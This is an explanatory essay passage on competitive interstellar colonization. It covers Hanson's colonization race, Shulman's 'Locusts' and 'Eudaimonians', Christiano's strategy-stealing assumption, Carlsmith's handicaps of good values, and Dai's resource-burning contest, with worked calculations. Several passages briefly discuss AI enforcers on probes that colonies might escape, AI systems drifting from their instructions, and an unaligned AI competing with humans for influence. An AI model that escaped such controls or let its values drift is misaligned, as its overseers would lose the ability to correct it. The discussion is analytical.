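Small delays and accidents gradually cause most lineages to fall behind the front, where other settlers have already taken many of the sites. Hanson finds that lineages that have fallen behind stay longer at each site and, if seed design is fixed, launch more seeds at lower speeds. In the 2008 essay, they take desperate gambles to catch up, since good luck might follow a delay. For example, a settler might prefer an even chance of going much faster or much slower to a guaranteed middling speed.

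If seeds cannot outrun light and the loss rate never falls below 1% per light-year, settlers in a wave moving at 0.826*c* will not accept a site where they would grow by less than about 4.7% a year. They would ignore resources that only support slower growth, which might include most of a star's light. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks.

Some good sites should also remain empty, because settlers need more and more seeds to find each empty site as a region fills up, and no colony has unlimited resources. But if a colony could launch at most a million seeds, at random targets, this limit would ensure only that about one site in a million stayed empty.

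In the 1998 paper, a colony puts nearly all of its capital into seeds at once, and anyone left behind tries to leave as soon as possible. The region behind the front is therefore almost deserted. Hanson used this to explain how colonists could have passed our part of the galaxy and left it looking untouched. In this model, the fastest claimants use a site and move on, contrary to the objection that they would end up holding most of what they claim. Slower settlers with different values could then live on what remained. Hanson mentions such second waves but does not model them, and counts this among the paper's most serious omissions. A second wave from the same origin would cover less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed.

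The 2008 essay reaches a different conclusion because it assumes a few colonists stay behind. They could develop their own site and then settle deserted ones nearby, soon filling the dead region. Since defense takes few resources, they could keep what they held indefinitely. Long after the front had passed, the region would belong to the descendants of whichever front-runners had left people behind.

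Hanson says the race selects against leaving people behind, but only weakly. In the earlier example, a colony that leaves 1% of its resources with those who stay must aim its seeds at sites 999 light-years away instead of 1,000, and over 10,000 light-years its lineage falls about one year behind. If it leaves half of its resources at every stop, it falls about 74 years behind on a journey of more than 12,000. The loss is small because the number of seeds needed grows exponentially with distance, so halving the number shortens the hop by only 7%. In a long enough race between perfectly matched rivals, even a year would matter, but random delays could hide such a small difference for many generations.

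Hanson therefore expects the values of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. The race selects for lineages that travel well, but hardly selects for what their members do with a star once they settle there, whether that is planting gardens or building prisons. The researcher Carl Shulman starts from a similar observation when he replies to pessimists about expansion that good purposes need not slow an expander much.

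### Keeping the colonies in line

This model assumes that nobody controls the colonists. In the 2008 essay, Hanson contrasts the uncoordinated race with a case in which a stable central government keeps all colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years. If those colonists wanted to expand slowly, expansion would be slow, because there would be no faster colonists for selection to favor.

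Hanson thinks the outcome depends on the period that begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send later, richer expeditions to overtake anyone who leaves against the rules. Once growth slows, it can no longer catch colonists who are far enough away and moving fast enough, or reliably hit them with long-range weapons. In Hanson's model, slower growth also makes leaving worthwhile, so the region would start to lose control at about the time when settlers had most reason to go.

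Colonists might carry the rules with them. Hal Finney, whose objection appears in Hanson's mailing-list post *Re: predictions if wave passed here* (2000), doubted that intelligent beings would deliberately start a race that burned everything. He thought a normal colonization effort might turn into one, but asked whether the founders could prevent this by locking certain principles into their daughter colonies. A recent version of the idea, from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), is to put an AI on every craft to enforce the rules wherever it lands. Such a lock would have to be extremely reliable, because if one colony in a million escaped it and expanded faster than the rest, its descendants could eventually take over the front.

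Even without such a lock, selection would be limited if colonies copied their founders' values exactly, because the front could become no more expansionist than the most expansionist founder. Hanson replies that one or two founders who put winning above everything else might suffice, given enough generations.

### Many short hops or a few long ones

The number of generations may be the weakest point in the model. In the running example, seeds cross the Milky Way in about 100 hops because too few would survive a nonstop flight. A seed that flew 10,000 light-years nonstop would arrive 1,000 years before the front, but with losses of 1% per light-year, a colony would have to launch about 10^43 seeds for one to survive. If the loss rate were 1,000 times lower, about nine in ten would survive, and seeds would not need to stop.

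Hanson assumes in the 2008 essay that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that much longer voyages are feasible. They describe a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams, with rockets to slow it down on arrival. About six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start sending such machines directly to every galaxy within reach. Each machine could then send copies of itself to the stars in its new galaxy. Colonization would therefore involve only two or three generations, giving selection very little opportunity to change anyone's values.

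The universe's expansion gradually slows a coasting craft, which gives travelers between galaxies some reason to stop and speed up again. Sandberg reports that a craft launched at half the speed of light could reach galaxies about 4 billion light-years away. If it stopped to speed up again every billion years, it could reach about 7.5 billion light-years, and stopping more often would add almost nothing. So even craft that gain from stopping might stop only a few times.

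The blog post *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* argues that competition would undo this plan. A machine that lands at one star needs tens of thousands of years to spread across its new galaxy. A rival that copied itself in flight could reach the whole galaxy at once, so it might take most of the stars even if it set out 10,000 years later. One commenter objected that a craft must either stop to collect material or accelerate the material to its own speed, either of which takes a lot of energy. They thought that flying straight at 0.99*c* would be faster than flying at 0.999*c* with detours. If that is right, long direct flights would win, and the selection effect would be weak. Nobody yet knows enough about seeds and interstellar dust to settle this.

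Hanson also assumes that neighboring sites gain little by working together. On Earth the opposite has often been true, and people far behind a frontier have competed successfully with people on it. If a thousand cooperating stars could build much better seeds than one star, settled regions might overtake their own pioneers. Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions as a whole will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

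### Cruelty and waste

The formula for *G* does not include how a colony treats anyone, so two colonies with the same resources, seeds and losses advance at the same speed, even if volunteers built one and slaves built the other. Hanson describes life at the front as hard and without luxuries, but says colonists can still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in it. Colonies at the front would probably have little to do with one another, so they would have few outsiders to mistreat. An intense race might also favor close cooperation within a lineage, because relatives who agree on targets avoid wasting seeds by sending them to the same site.

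Cruelty would help a colony in the race if it made the colony grow faster. Suppose a decent colony refuses to overwork its people, and this lowers its growth rate from 10% to 9.9% a year. Over 10,000 light-years, its lineage falls about 10 years behind. That is 10 times the delay from giving up 1% of resources at each launch, because the slower growth applies throughout the colony's life. But the model doesn't cover whether cruelty speeds up growth at all, which depends on labor and technology.

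Hanson never estimates how much of the universe's resources the race would burn, though the paper's title suggests enormous waste. The leading-edge condition implies that front-running colonies spend nearly everything they have built on seeds, most of which are lost, but not that they use up most of what was there. If a colony captured all of its star's light for 100 years and then left, and the star shone for another 10 billion years, the colony would have used about a hundred-millionth of the light. A colony that found a way to turn the star itself into fuel would do far more damage. One assumption of the 2008 essay is that settlers use up resources that nobody can quickly reuse. How much they could profitably burn depends on physics, and Sandberg doubts that speed alone would require burning much.

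## Whether good purposes slow an expander down

Premise 5 would be true if caring about anything besides expansion held an expander back. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that it would barely slow an expander down. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The *Eudaimonians* want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The *Locusts* want only to spread as fast as possible, and they create little welfare, or even create misery. If the Locusts were certain to capture nearly everything, nobody could do much about the loss. But if the two sides split the universe evenly without waste, the result would be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

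Shulman expected a roughly even split, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly top speed and wait to produce welfare until they have reached the most distant galaxies available.

### The weight of a purpose

A probe that builds more probes needs an AI to run the mission, detailed star charts, and enough technical knowledge to create an industry from raw materials. Shulman thinks this could take many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to eventually produce welfare might increase that by a billionth. They could be as simple as an order to obey later messages from home.

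Data would also be a small part of the probe's mass, most of which would be engines, shielding and factory equipment. So Shulman guesses that carrying a purpose might slow travel by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Collisions, supernovas and uneven distances between stars would matter far more. Even if the penalty were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

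In an endless universe, faster probes would eventually surround slower ones and take everything beyond them, however small the speed penalty. But if the two civilizations started 10 light-years apart and the penalty were a trillionth, the faster probes would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to gain 10 light-years on the slower ones. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years out of reach.

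### Waiting for the race to end

Hanson, replying to Shulman, agreed with much of this. He said a civilization that controls a large part of the early frontier can end up with a large part of the resources that nobody uses up in the race. But it must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a site for its own purposes only once the site can no longer help much in the race. Hanson thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

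Waiting until the very end could be a mistake, though. Hanson referred Shulman to the part of the 2008 essay about colonists who stay behind, where he notes that the earlier they settle, the more of the deserted sites around them they can claim. Eudaimonians who sent everything forward for a billion years might find that others had filled the galaxies behind them. They would do better to leave a few caretakers at each stop, which in the earlier example delayed a lineage by only about a year over 10,000 light-years.

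Another reader objected that settlers who fell behind would do research, gather energy and beam the results to the front by laser. The old sites would then stay useful for longer, and the Eudaimonians would have to wait longer to enjoy them. Shulman expected such help to matter less as the universe filled up, because fewer new colonies would be left to found.

Another reader doubted that anyone would send happiness to the stars, since it would pay the builders nothing. Shulman thought a plan to launch Locusts would attract even less support, because the first launches would take a huge effort and people are more likely to back probes that eventually make something they value. Probes might even send goods home. Within the galaxy, slow ships could return a mass as great as Jupiter's over many millions of years, burning only a moderate part of it as fuel. The reader replied that investors might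 instead pay for private digital utopias, some of which could contain suffering. This matters because Shulman's argument applies to almost any purpose that can wait, and instructions for causing suffering would weigh no more than instructions for creating happiness.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the general principle behind Shulman's argument. Suppose an AI system whose goals humans do not share controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the rest. The assumption is that a group of humans with the same resources as the AI could follow a similar plan to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much. If 99 such groups do this, each ends up with about as much influence as the AI, and humans keep about 99% of the total. The influence has to be *flexible*, meaning people can decide later what to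 use it for.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some board games, such as Hex, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof relies on each move being equally useful to both players, but in a land race the same move may suit one rival much better than another.

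If every group could copy the fastest strategy equally well, scruples would be unrelated to growth, and the covariance in premise 5 would be zero. Each group would then keep its initial share of resources. This is good only for groups that start with a large share, and a tyrant who starts with a tenth would also keep it.

Christiano suggested in 2013 that some people might increase their share because selection favors patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. Tomasik (2013) quotes this argument in *The Future of Darwinism* and accepts that far-sighted altruists could remain competitive, but expects them to stay a minority. Governments, corporations and rich people also plan ahead, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. Tomasik adds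 that much of today's altruism comes from emotions that serve no strategic purpose, and that this altruism may disappear.

*Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of Christiano's 2013 argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. It also restates the argument as a contrast between people who care about the long term and those who care about the short term, because Christiano's own contrast between altruists and egoists makes the first premise much less plausible.

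### Races nobody wants and rivals who like them

Carlsmith doubts that good agents can always copy their rivals. The hardest case is a rival who enjoys the waste that others regret.

Suppose two civilizations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total resources burned in the contest. If both want to keep resources for later use, each does best by burning half of what it has. They split the new galaxy evenly, and each finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without burning anything, each would have a whole galaxy. Carlsmith puts arms races in the same category. Everybody would prefer to stop, even a paperclip maximizer, because resources burned in the contest cannot become paperclips.

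If one civilization is instead a locust that cares only about claiming more, it burns everything it has. The other does best by burning about 41% of its resources, but it wins only 29% of the new galaxy and finishes with a total of less than 0.6 of a galaxy. If the locust wants only territory, it might still agree to stop burning in return for the 71% it would have won anyway, which would leave the other civilization with about 0.8 of a galaxy. But this is a much worse deal than two keepers would make with each other. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast, Carlsmith likewise argues that whoever wants to use the resources for something else negotiates from the weaker position.

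If the locust values burning resources for its own sake, no deal can save any of them, because the locust would have to give up what it wants. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard, where one side's restraint gives the other no reason to hold back.

The contest may exaggerate the handicap because it rewards burning more so heavily. Suppose instead that a civilization had to burn a thousand times as much to double its effective effort. A keeper facing the same locust would then burn about 5% of its resources and win more than 42% of the new galaxy. It would end up with far more than the locust, which would have burned its half of the first galaxy to win a little over half of the second. How much locust-like values help therefore depends largely on how much extra territory burning more can gain. Carlsmith, who claims no expertise in the physics, gives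 the example of burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

### Six possible handicaps

Wanting to keep resources is one of several ways good values might put an agent at a disadvantage. A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal. The most competitive way to organize a society might involve suffering or tyranny. Good agents might have frail humans to protect. Rivals may also save resources by not caring whether their descendants share their values, or act faster because they never stop to think. Carlsmith also suggests that it might be easier to persuade people of some values than of others, so an agent with less persuasive values could lose supporters even if nobody could attack it.

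An audience member objected to Carlsmith that these differences could favor either side. Carlsmith agreed that the list is slightly unfair, because it lets the critic choose a different rival for each case. Bad agents can also have rules they will not break or weak creatures they want to protect. Christiano's assumption would be very surprising if it had to hold against every possible set of values, but it may hold against the rivals that actually arise.

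The table sorts the main possibilities, including the purpose that Shulman's probes carry.

| Possible handicap | Does it cost speed? | Can it wait until after settlement? | Does it matter if nobody can be attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a purpose | Almost none | No, but the purpose itself can | Barely |
| Wanting to keep resources | Yes, if burning them buys speed | No | Yes |
| Stopping to reflect | Yes, before launch | Mostly | Yes |
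| Refusing to harm or deceive | Sometimes | No | Less |
| Guarding against value drift | Probably little | No | Yes |
| Protecting fragile beings | Little, if they stay at home | Mostly | Much less |

An expander that **wants to keep resources** can't put off saving them until the race is over, because a burned star is gone. Nearly every expander has this handicap, including paperclip maximizers, so it has little to do with goodness. Shulman thinks it would matter mainly toward the end. Early in the race, burning one star might help a lineage claim thousands of others, so the Eudaimonians would burn it as readily as the Locusts. The Eudaimonians would hold back only when few sites were left to claim.

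Civilizations that value computation have a special reason to save energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that computing takes less energy as the universe cools, so energy kept until the far future could do up to 10^30 times as much computation as it could now. Such a civilization still gains by burning energy to expand if it claims more than it burns, because the same factor applies to both. If it burns one star to claim two, it ends up with twice as much energy to save. It therefore has no reason to expand slowly, and Sandberg and colleagues expect it to expand first and then wait.

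**Reflection** can mostly wait if probes obey messages sent after them. With the front moving at 0.826 times the speed of light, as in Hanson's model, a civilization could launch its probes, spend 1,000 years deciding what it wanted, and then send instructions that would reach the nearer colonies first and the front about 5,700 years after launch. With the flexible influence Christiano requires, it wouldn't need a finished theory of the good before setting out. But the probes would need to recognize genuine orders and reject forged ones. The civilization would also still need to consider before launch whether to expand at all and whether its plan would do serious harm. In Carlsmith's example, an agent follows a strategy that involves great suffering simply because it never thinks about the suffering, which would have horrified it if it had taken the time to reflect.

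**Refusing to harm or deceive** covers several rules. A rule against attacking others is no handicap when defense is strong. A rule against lying might still be one, since a dishonest expander could, for example, announce false destinations so that rivals sent their probes elsewhere. A rule against exploiting one's own people might be a bigger handicap, because secure borders don't make exploitation any less useful. Carlsmith points out that we have only a century or two of evidence for the hope that liberal societies are also the most competitive, and that it comes from a small sample of the possible ways to run a society.

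An agent can't put off acting on these scruples until the settlement phase is over, because the harm would already have happened. An agent that weighs suffering against other harms could accept some of it to keep a galaxy from a worse owner, and so could still copy a ruthless rival, but one that treats the rule against causing suffering as absolute could not.

Even a peaceful race could cause suffering if the probes can feel. One of Shulman's readers worried that a probe running out of energy might experience something like starvation, and most probes in a race like Hanson's would fail. Shulman replied that probes would consist mainly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds, and that even if their control programs were as miserable as possible, the minds that settlers later created would far outnumber them. The reader conceded that the worry was probably too pessimistic.

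**Guarding against value drift** must continue throughout the expansion. Protecting the instructions themselves is easy. Suppose a probe carries three copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption. If the errors are independent and the probe uses the majority value for each bit, it will misread a given bit about three times in a trillion. If the instructions take up a billionth of the probe's data, a thousand copies would take up a millionth. Assadi adds that drifted AI systems could return to an earlier saved state.

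It is harder to make sure a colony still understands its instructions the same way after learning a great deal. An expander that does not care about this can skip the work. Carlsmith also worries about this work succeeding too well, since a civilization that prevents all change in its values cannot correct its moral mistakes.

**Fragile beings** slow expansion mainly if they have to travel or do the work. Carlsmith separates labor from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parents' concern for their children directs it. Humans could likewise stay home while machines settled the galaxy for them. Secure defense helps a great deal here because it stops an enemy from exploiting this arrangement by threatening the humans. Some disadvantage remains, because a civilization with people living around its star cannot turn the whole system into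 fuel.

Secure defense thus removes or reduces the handicaps that come from having enemies, but not those that come from the race itself. Of these, wanting to keep resources and refusing to exploit people seem most likely to matter, but how much depends on facts about spacecraft and labor that nobody yet knows.

### How locusts might arise

Someone might create locusts on purpose. Shulman thinks few people would find this exciting, but it would not take many. Carlsmith notes that some people admire strength and power for their own sake, and that the philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism naturally moves toward something like power maximization. If Land is right, the forces that produce locusts are already at work, and we should expect partial locusts long before complete ones.

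They could also arise by *drift*, if an agent that expands for the sake of something else comes to value expansion itself, much as someone who saves for retirement may grow unable to spend. Copying errors would rarely cause this in a well-protected machine. A mind that learns is at greater risk, because centuries of practice at expanding might change what it wants even if its original instructions stayed intact.

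Selection could then favor the changed colonies. Assadi suggests that purposes that no longer help in competition might disappear, as the feet of whales and dolphins did. But a useless foot slows a whale down, while selection against a purpose that reduced an expander's speed by only a trillionth would be extremely weak. Selection would be stronger against goals that changed behavior during the race, such as a dislike of burning stars or a tendency to settle down too soon.

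Hanson suggests that colonists might inherit a simple habit, such as launching seeds a fixed number of years after landing. If so, the winners of the race would have the best habits and whatever values their founders happened to give them. Selection for fast expansion produces locust-like values only where agents with other values expand more slowly.

In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith argues that selection could weaken moral motivation even if moral truths exist and every intelligent mind can see them. This challenges the hope that very intelligent agents would recognize what is good, so that no race could leave the universe to minds that didn't care. Competition favors correct mathematics because it makes an agent more powerful. But if being wrong about one branch of mathematics made an agent stronger, enough selection would produce agents that were excellent at mathematics except in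 that branch. Selection could weaken moral motivation in the same way wherever acting on it was a disadvantage.

### What a world of locusts might contain

The word "locust" suggests a mindless swarm, and Carlsmith has come to regret using it, partly because it labels some agents as pests before anyone has asked what they are like. Real locusts are poor competitors in the long run, because they strip a field without planning for the next one and can't build spacecraft. Agents that could win a race across the universe would have to be superintelligent, with a deep understanding of science and advanced technology.

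Such minds might be conscious. Nobody knows what consciousness requires, but it may come with any mind that can model the world and itself and examine its own thoughts. If it does, competition could not remove it without also removing useful abilities. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, though it might be connected to agents getting what they want. Beauty seems doubtful too. Carlsmith finds missiles not especially beautiful and factories only moderately so, although some people think that anything that works well is beautiful, as a gazelle is.

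Cooperation is more likely to survive because it is useful. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep helping one another in return for help, even under intense competition, but thinks compassion for the powerless might not survive. Carlsmith has a similar doubt, since agents that are kind only when it benefits them have no reason to be kind to the weak. A locust world might at least be varied, because its inhabitants could keep adopting new strategies, like species in an ecosystem, instead of filling space with identical objects.

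Carlsmith's main reason for doubt is that two things that ordinarily occur together can stop doing so when something selects hard for only one of them. Competition produced humans, who are conscious and often kind, but this doesn't show that more competition would produce more of what we value. In Carlsmith's illustration, a small fish gives rise to a middle-sized one, which is pleased with the result and sees no reason to stop. The middle-sized fish then gives rise to a big one, which eats it. Carlsmith thinks a world of unrestrained competition is likely enough to be really bad that we shouldn't simply allow it to happen.

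Fin, who interviewed Carlsmith for ForeCast, asked whether the winners might relax once they held every star and had no rivals, then reflect on what was good and act on it. Carlsmith thought this possible if competition really ended before selection had destroyed their motivation to do good. A short settlement phase with only a few generations of colonies would give them the best chance. Even then, the winners would have to govern a vast civilization, and selection could continue inside it.

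## What delay, slowness and racing cost

Even in a short settlement phase, an expander with good motives can lose territory because of them. An expander that stops to reflect leaves late, one that carries a purpose may travel slightly slower, and one that wants to save resources may burn less than its rivals. In simple models, these handicaps differ enormously in size.

### Leaving late

Shulman's two civilizations set out at about the same time, and he did not work out how a late start would change the outcome. Suppose both send out craft at the same speed *v*, as a fraction of the speed of light, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one leaves *h* years late, its rival's craft have already covered *hv* light-years, so the late civilization gets a site only if it starts more than *hv* light-years closer to it than its rival does.

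For very distant sites, the difference in distance depends only on direction. A site directly behind the late civilization, as seen from its rival, is *d* light-years closer to the late civilization. A site off to the side is equally far from both. At an angle θ from the direction pointing away from the rival, the advantage is *d* cos θ. The late civilization therefore gets the sites for which cos θ is greater than *hv*/*d*. These fill a cone that opens away from the rival and contains a share of distant territory equal to

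(1 − *hv*/*d*)/2.

If the civilizations start 10 light-years apart and travel at nearly the speed of light, launching one year late cuts the latecomer's share from 50% to 45%. A five-year delay leaves it 25%. A ten-year delay leaves it nothing, because the rival's craft reach its home just as it is about to launch. The rival then holds all the space around the latecomer and might stop it from launching. Delay does less damage when craft are slower. At half the speed of light, a five-year delay leaves the latecomer 37.5%, and it takes a 20-year delay to lose everything.

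A civilization without rivals has far less reason to hurry. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how much territory we lose by waiting. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and the expansion of space carries about three of them out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and waiting a billion years about 20%. A five-year delay would therefore lose a lone civilization about a billionth of what it could have had, but with a neighbor 10 light-years away, the latecomer would lose half its share. Nearly all the loss from a short delay comes from rivals, and it falls only on the latecomer, because somebody else gets the sites it misses.

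A group can make up for a late start if it uses the extra time to build faster craft. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion offsets a year's wait. This suggests that rational competitors would all wait until their technology stopped improving. The group with more resources could then reach every target first, so the weaker group has a reason to launch early and in secret. It might also hope to copy its rival's research later.

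### Moving slightly slower

A slower civilization that leaves on time loses ground gradually. If its craft are slower by a fraction ε, they fall ε*r* light-years behind over a journey of *r* light-years. It gets about half of the sites near home, but its share shrinks with distance and reaches zero where ε*r* equals *d*. Its rival encloses it beyond that distance. Its final territory is a ball *d*/ε light-years across, with its home just inside the edge nearest the rival.

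If the civilizations start 10 light-years apart and one's craft are slower by one part in a trillion, as Shulman guessed, the slower civilization gets 49.96% of the territory within 10 billion light-years of home. If the difference in speed were 100 times as large, it would still get 46%. If the difference were one part in a billion, its rival would enclose it at 10 billion light-years, leaving it an eighth of the territory within that distance. A difference of one part in a million would leave it about one part in 8 billion.

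Rivals in the same solar system start from almost the same point, so the slower one has no direction in which a shorter trip protects it. If its craft were slower by one part in a trillion, they would arrive about four days after its rival's at any site 10 billion light-years away. If arrival times were perfectly predictable, the slower rival would lose every distant site.

For a craft launched at 99% of the speed of light, an error of one part in a million in the launch energy shifts its arrival a billion light-years away by about 18 years, ignoring the expansion of space. With that much random variation on both sides, a four-day difference in departure would have no noticeable effect. If the errors followed a bell curve, a group that left ten years late would still win about a third of the sites at that distance. It would win almost none close to home, where the variation is days or less.

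### Where the race ends

These results depend on how far anyone can travel. The expansion of the universe is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies away from us, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), most of the galaxies in images like the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, although we can see the light they gave off long ago.

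Craft that travel at a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach that fraction of the distance light can. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth of the volume. Ord describes a way of measuring distance and time in which light follows straight lines even though the universe is expanding. The geometry above therefore still works for distant galaxies, provided that craft stop and relaunch often enough to keep up their speed.

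The limit protects a slightly slower civilization by ending the race before its losses, which grow with distance, become large. It doesn't help a late civilization, which loses the same share of territory at 1,000 light-years as at 10 billion.

The limit could disappear if the standard account of the universe is wrong. Ord notes that if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating, travelers could eventually reach any number of galaxies. Even the smallest difference in speed would then become decisive. The measurements available to Ord fitted the standard account but did not rule out every alternative. In an endless reachable universe, however, civilizations would run into others that had arisen independently. If these neighbors blocked further expansion at a billion light-years, a civilization slower by one part in a billion would still get about 46% of the territory it contested with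 its original rival.

### What speed costs

Rivals who know that small differences in speed can matter will try to go faster. Launching a craft of mass *m* takes (γ − 1)*mc*² of energy, where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²) and *v* is again a fraction of the speed of light. *mc*² is the craft's rest energy, the energy equivalent of its mass.

The craft may also have to carry fuel for braking. Sandberg considers an ideal rocket that turns all its fuel into light. It must start its journey with √((1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*)) times the mass of its payload. Multiplying this by γ gives the total mass and energy needed, which is 1/(1 − *v*) times the payload's own. The table gives both energy requirements, and its travel times ignore the expansion of space.

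| Speed | Launch energy, without braking fuel (payload's rest energy = 1) | Total mass and energy, with braking fuel (payload = 1) | Years to cross a million light-years | Years saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.3 | 10 | 1,111,000 | – |
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 100 | 1,010,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.999*c* | 21 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 9,100 |
| 0.9999*c* | 70 | 10,000 | 1,000,100 | 900 |

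If a craft must carry fuel for braking, each extra nine in its speed, such as going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c*, takes ten times the resources and saves about a tenth as much time as the previous nine. Real engines would do much worse. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that bringing a 30-gram machine to rest from 0.99*c* would take a 3.2-kilogram craft with an antimatter rocket, a craft of more than a billion tonnes with a fusion rocket, and one heavier than Jupiter with a fission rocket.

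Higher speed also reduces the number of craft that a fixed stock of resources can launch. If the craft carry no braking fuel, a civilization that converts mass perfectly into launch energy can put a fraction 1/γ of its stock into the craft. Raising the speed from 0.9*c* to 0.99*c* therefore cuts the number of craft by about two-thirds.

Racers might still spend energy on extra speed, because saving a little time can win a lot of territory. Suppose two civilizations 10 light-years apart both launch at 0.99*c*. If one goes faster by just one part in 100 million, it will have enclosed the other by the time it has expanded a billion light-years. The increase adds less than a millionth to its launch energy. Neither can safely settle for a lower speed, so each has reason to keep increasing its speed until something stops it.

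The thin gas between the stars might limit how fast a craft can travel. Sandberg estimates that this gas would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A long, thin craft could go faster, and a heavier shield would help against dust, but both measures have limits.

Sandberg asks how much territory a civilization would have to harvest to reach such limits. The most extreme limit considered is a γ of 100 million, at which a craft would hit the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang hard enough to create new particles. Sandberg thinks a single solar system could supply enough energy to launch craft to every target at 0.87*c*. Launching at a γ of 100 million takes about 100 million times as much energy, so 100 million solar systems should be enough, or about 0.04% of the stars in the Milky Way. This leaves out braking fuel, which would enormously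 increase the total, but heat and dust would probably stop racers long before they reached that speed. Sandberg concludes that pursuing speed would use only a very small part of the resources within reach.

### One launch for every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy shows how little a first launch might take. Automated machines would mine Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector would power further mining, so the machines would use up the whole planet in about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, would then fire the probes, so the probes would have to carry fuel only for braking.

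Fission-powered probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, fusion-powered probes at 0.8*c* about 760 million, and antimatter-powered probes at 0.99*c* about 4.1 billion. The plan allows two probes for each galaxy at the lower speeds but 40 at 0.99*c*, where even a microscopic grain of dust could destroy a probe. The fusion launch takes six hours of the Sun's energy, and the antimatter launch takes less than two and a half. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years, still far shorter than the journey.

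The plan weakens Hanson's picture because selection would act over only two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the founders would find it easier to keep control and that, apart from the risk of collisions, a distant galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one.

But direct launch makes timing more important, because one group could send probes to claim billions of galaxies before another had built its launchers. The second group's loss depends on where the probes land. Suppose each group lands one probe in the same galaxy, the two landing sites are 50,000 light-years apart, and both groups then spread at nearly the speed of light. By the earlier formula, which is only approximate inside a galaxy, a group that arrives 10 years after the other loses almost nothing, and one that arrives 10,000 years later still gets roughly 40% of the stars.

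The first group could prevent this by aiming a separate probe at every star. By Sandberg's figures, the resources of one solar system could launch more than 5 million kilograms toward each star in the reachable universe at about 0.96*c*. Hitting a single star from billions of light-years away would be harder. If the first group could do it, a lead of a few years might again win nearly everything, at least where arrival times were predictable enough.

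Dust is one of the weakest points in the plan. The number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. At the density Armstrong and Sandberg assume, reaching each of the farthest galaxies at 0.99*c* takes about 31 probes. If such grains were ten times as common, it would take more than 700 trillion. Sending that many to every galaxy would use the Sun's energy output for nearly 5 billion years. Better shielding or slower probes might help. Otherwise, travelers would have to make shorter hops, as Hanson assumed.

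### Would a race burn much?

In 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, debated how many resources a race to claim space would use up. The debate began with *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, in which Dai argues that good agents cannot always copy their rivals' strategies. Copying works best when the total to be divided is fixed. Dai thinks space is more like a commons, which competitors can ruin by using up resources to grab a larger share.

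Dai adds that a large stock of resources may be worth more than the same resources held in separate parts, because a black hole's capacity to absorb waste heat and disorder grows faster than its mass. If value rose with the square of mass, two civilizations that peacefully split a galaxy in half would each get a quarter of its potential value. The other half would be lost even if neither civilization burned any resources.

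Greenblatt thought a ruinous race was possible but unlikely, partly because the parties could negotiate and few would have strongly locust-like values. Greenblatt also guessed that even without a deal they would use up few of their resources, since a very small fraction would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed.

Dai replied by quoting a passage, written by a language model, in which racers would have to turn almost everything into propulsion. Another participant objected that this was not quantitative enough. They said that pushing a craft closer to the speed of light eventually brings no useful advantage, and that by the time colonies had harvested the matter in the middle of the universe, the frontier might be far away. Dai agreed about speed but suggested that racers could gain by sending more ships, including warships.

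### Solving Dai's contest

Dai illustrated the danger with the contest described earlier, in which each civilization starts with half a galaxy. If one burns *a* and the other *b*, the first ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first term is what it saves, and the second is its share of the new galaxy. Burning a little more reduces its savings by the same amount and raises its share at the rate *b*/(*a* + *b*)². It does best when the gain equals the loss, which happens when (*a* + *b*)² = *b*. If both civilizations do this, *a* and *b* are both 0.25, so each burns half its stock.

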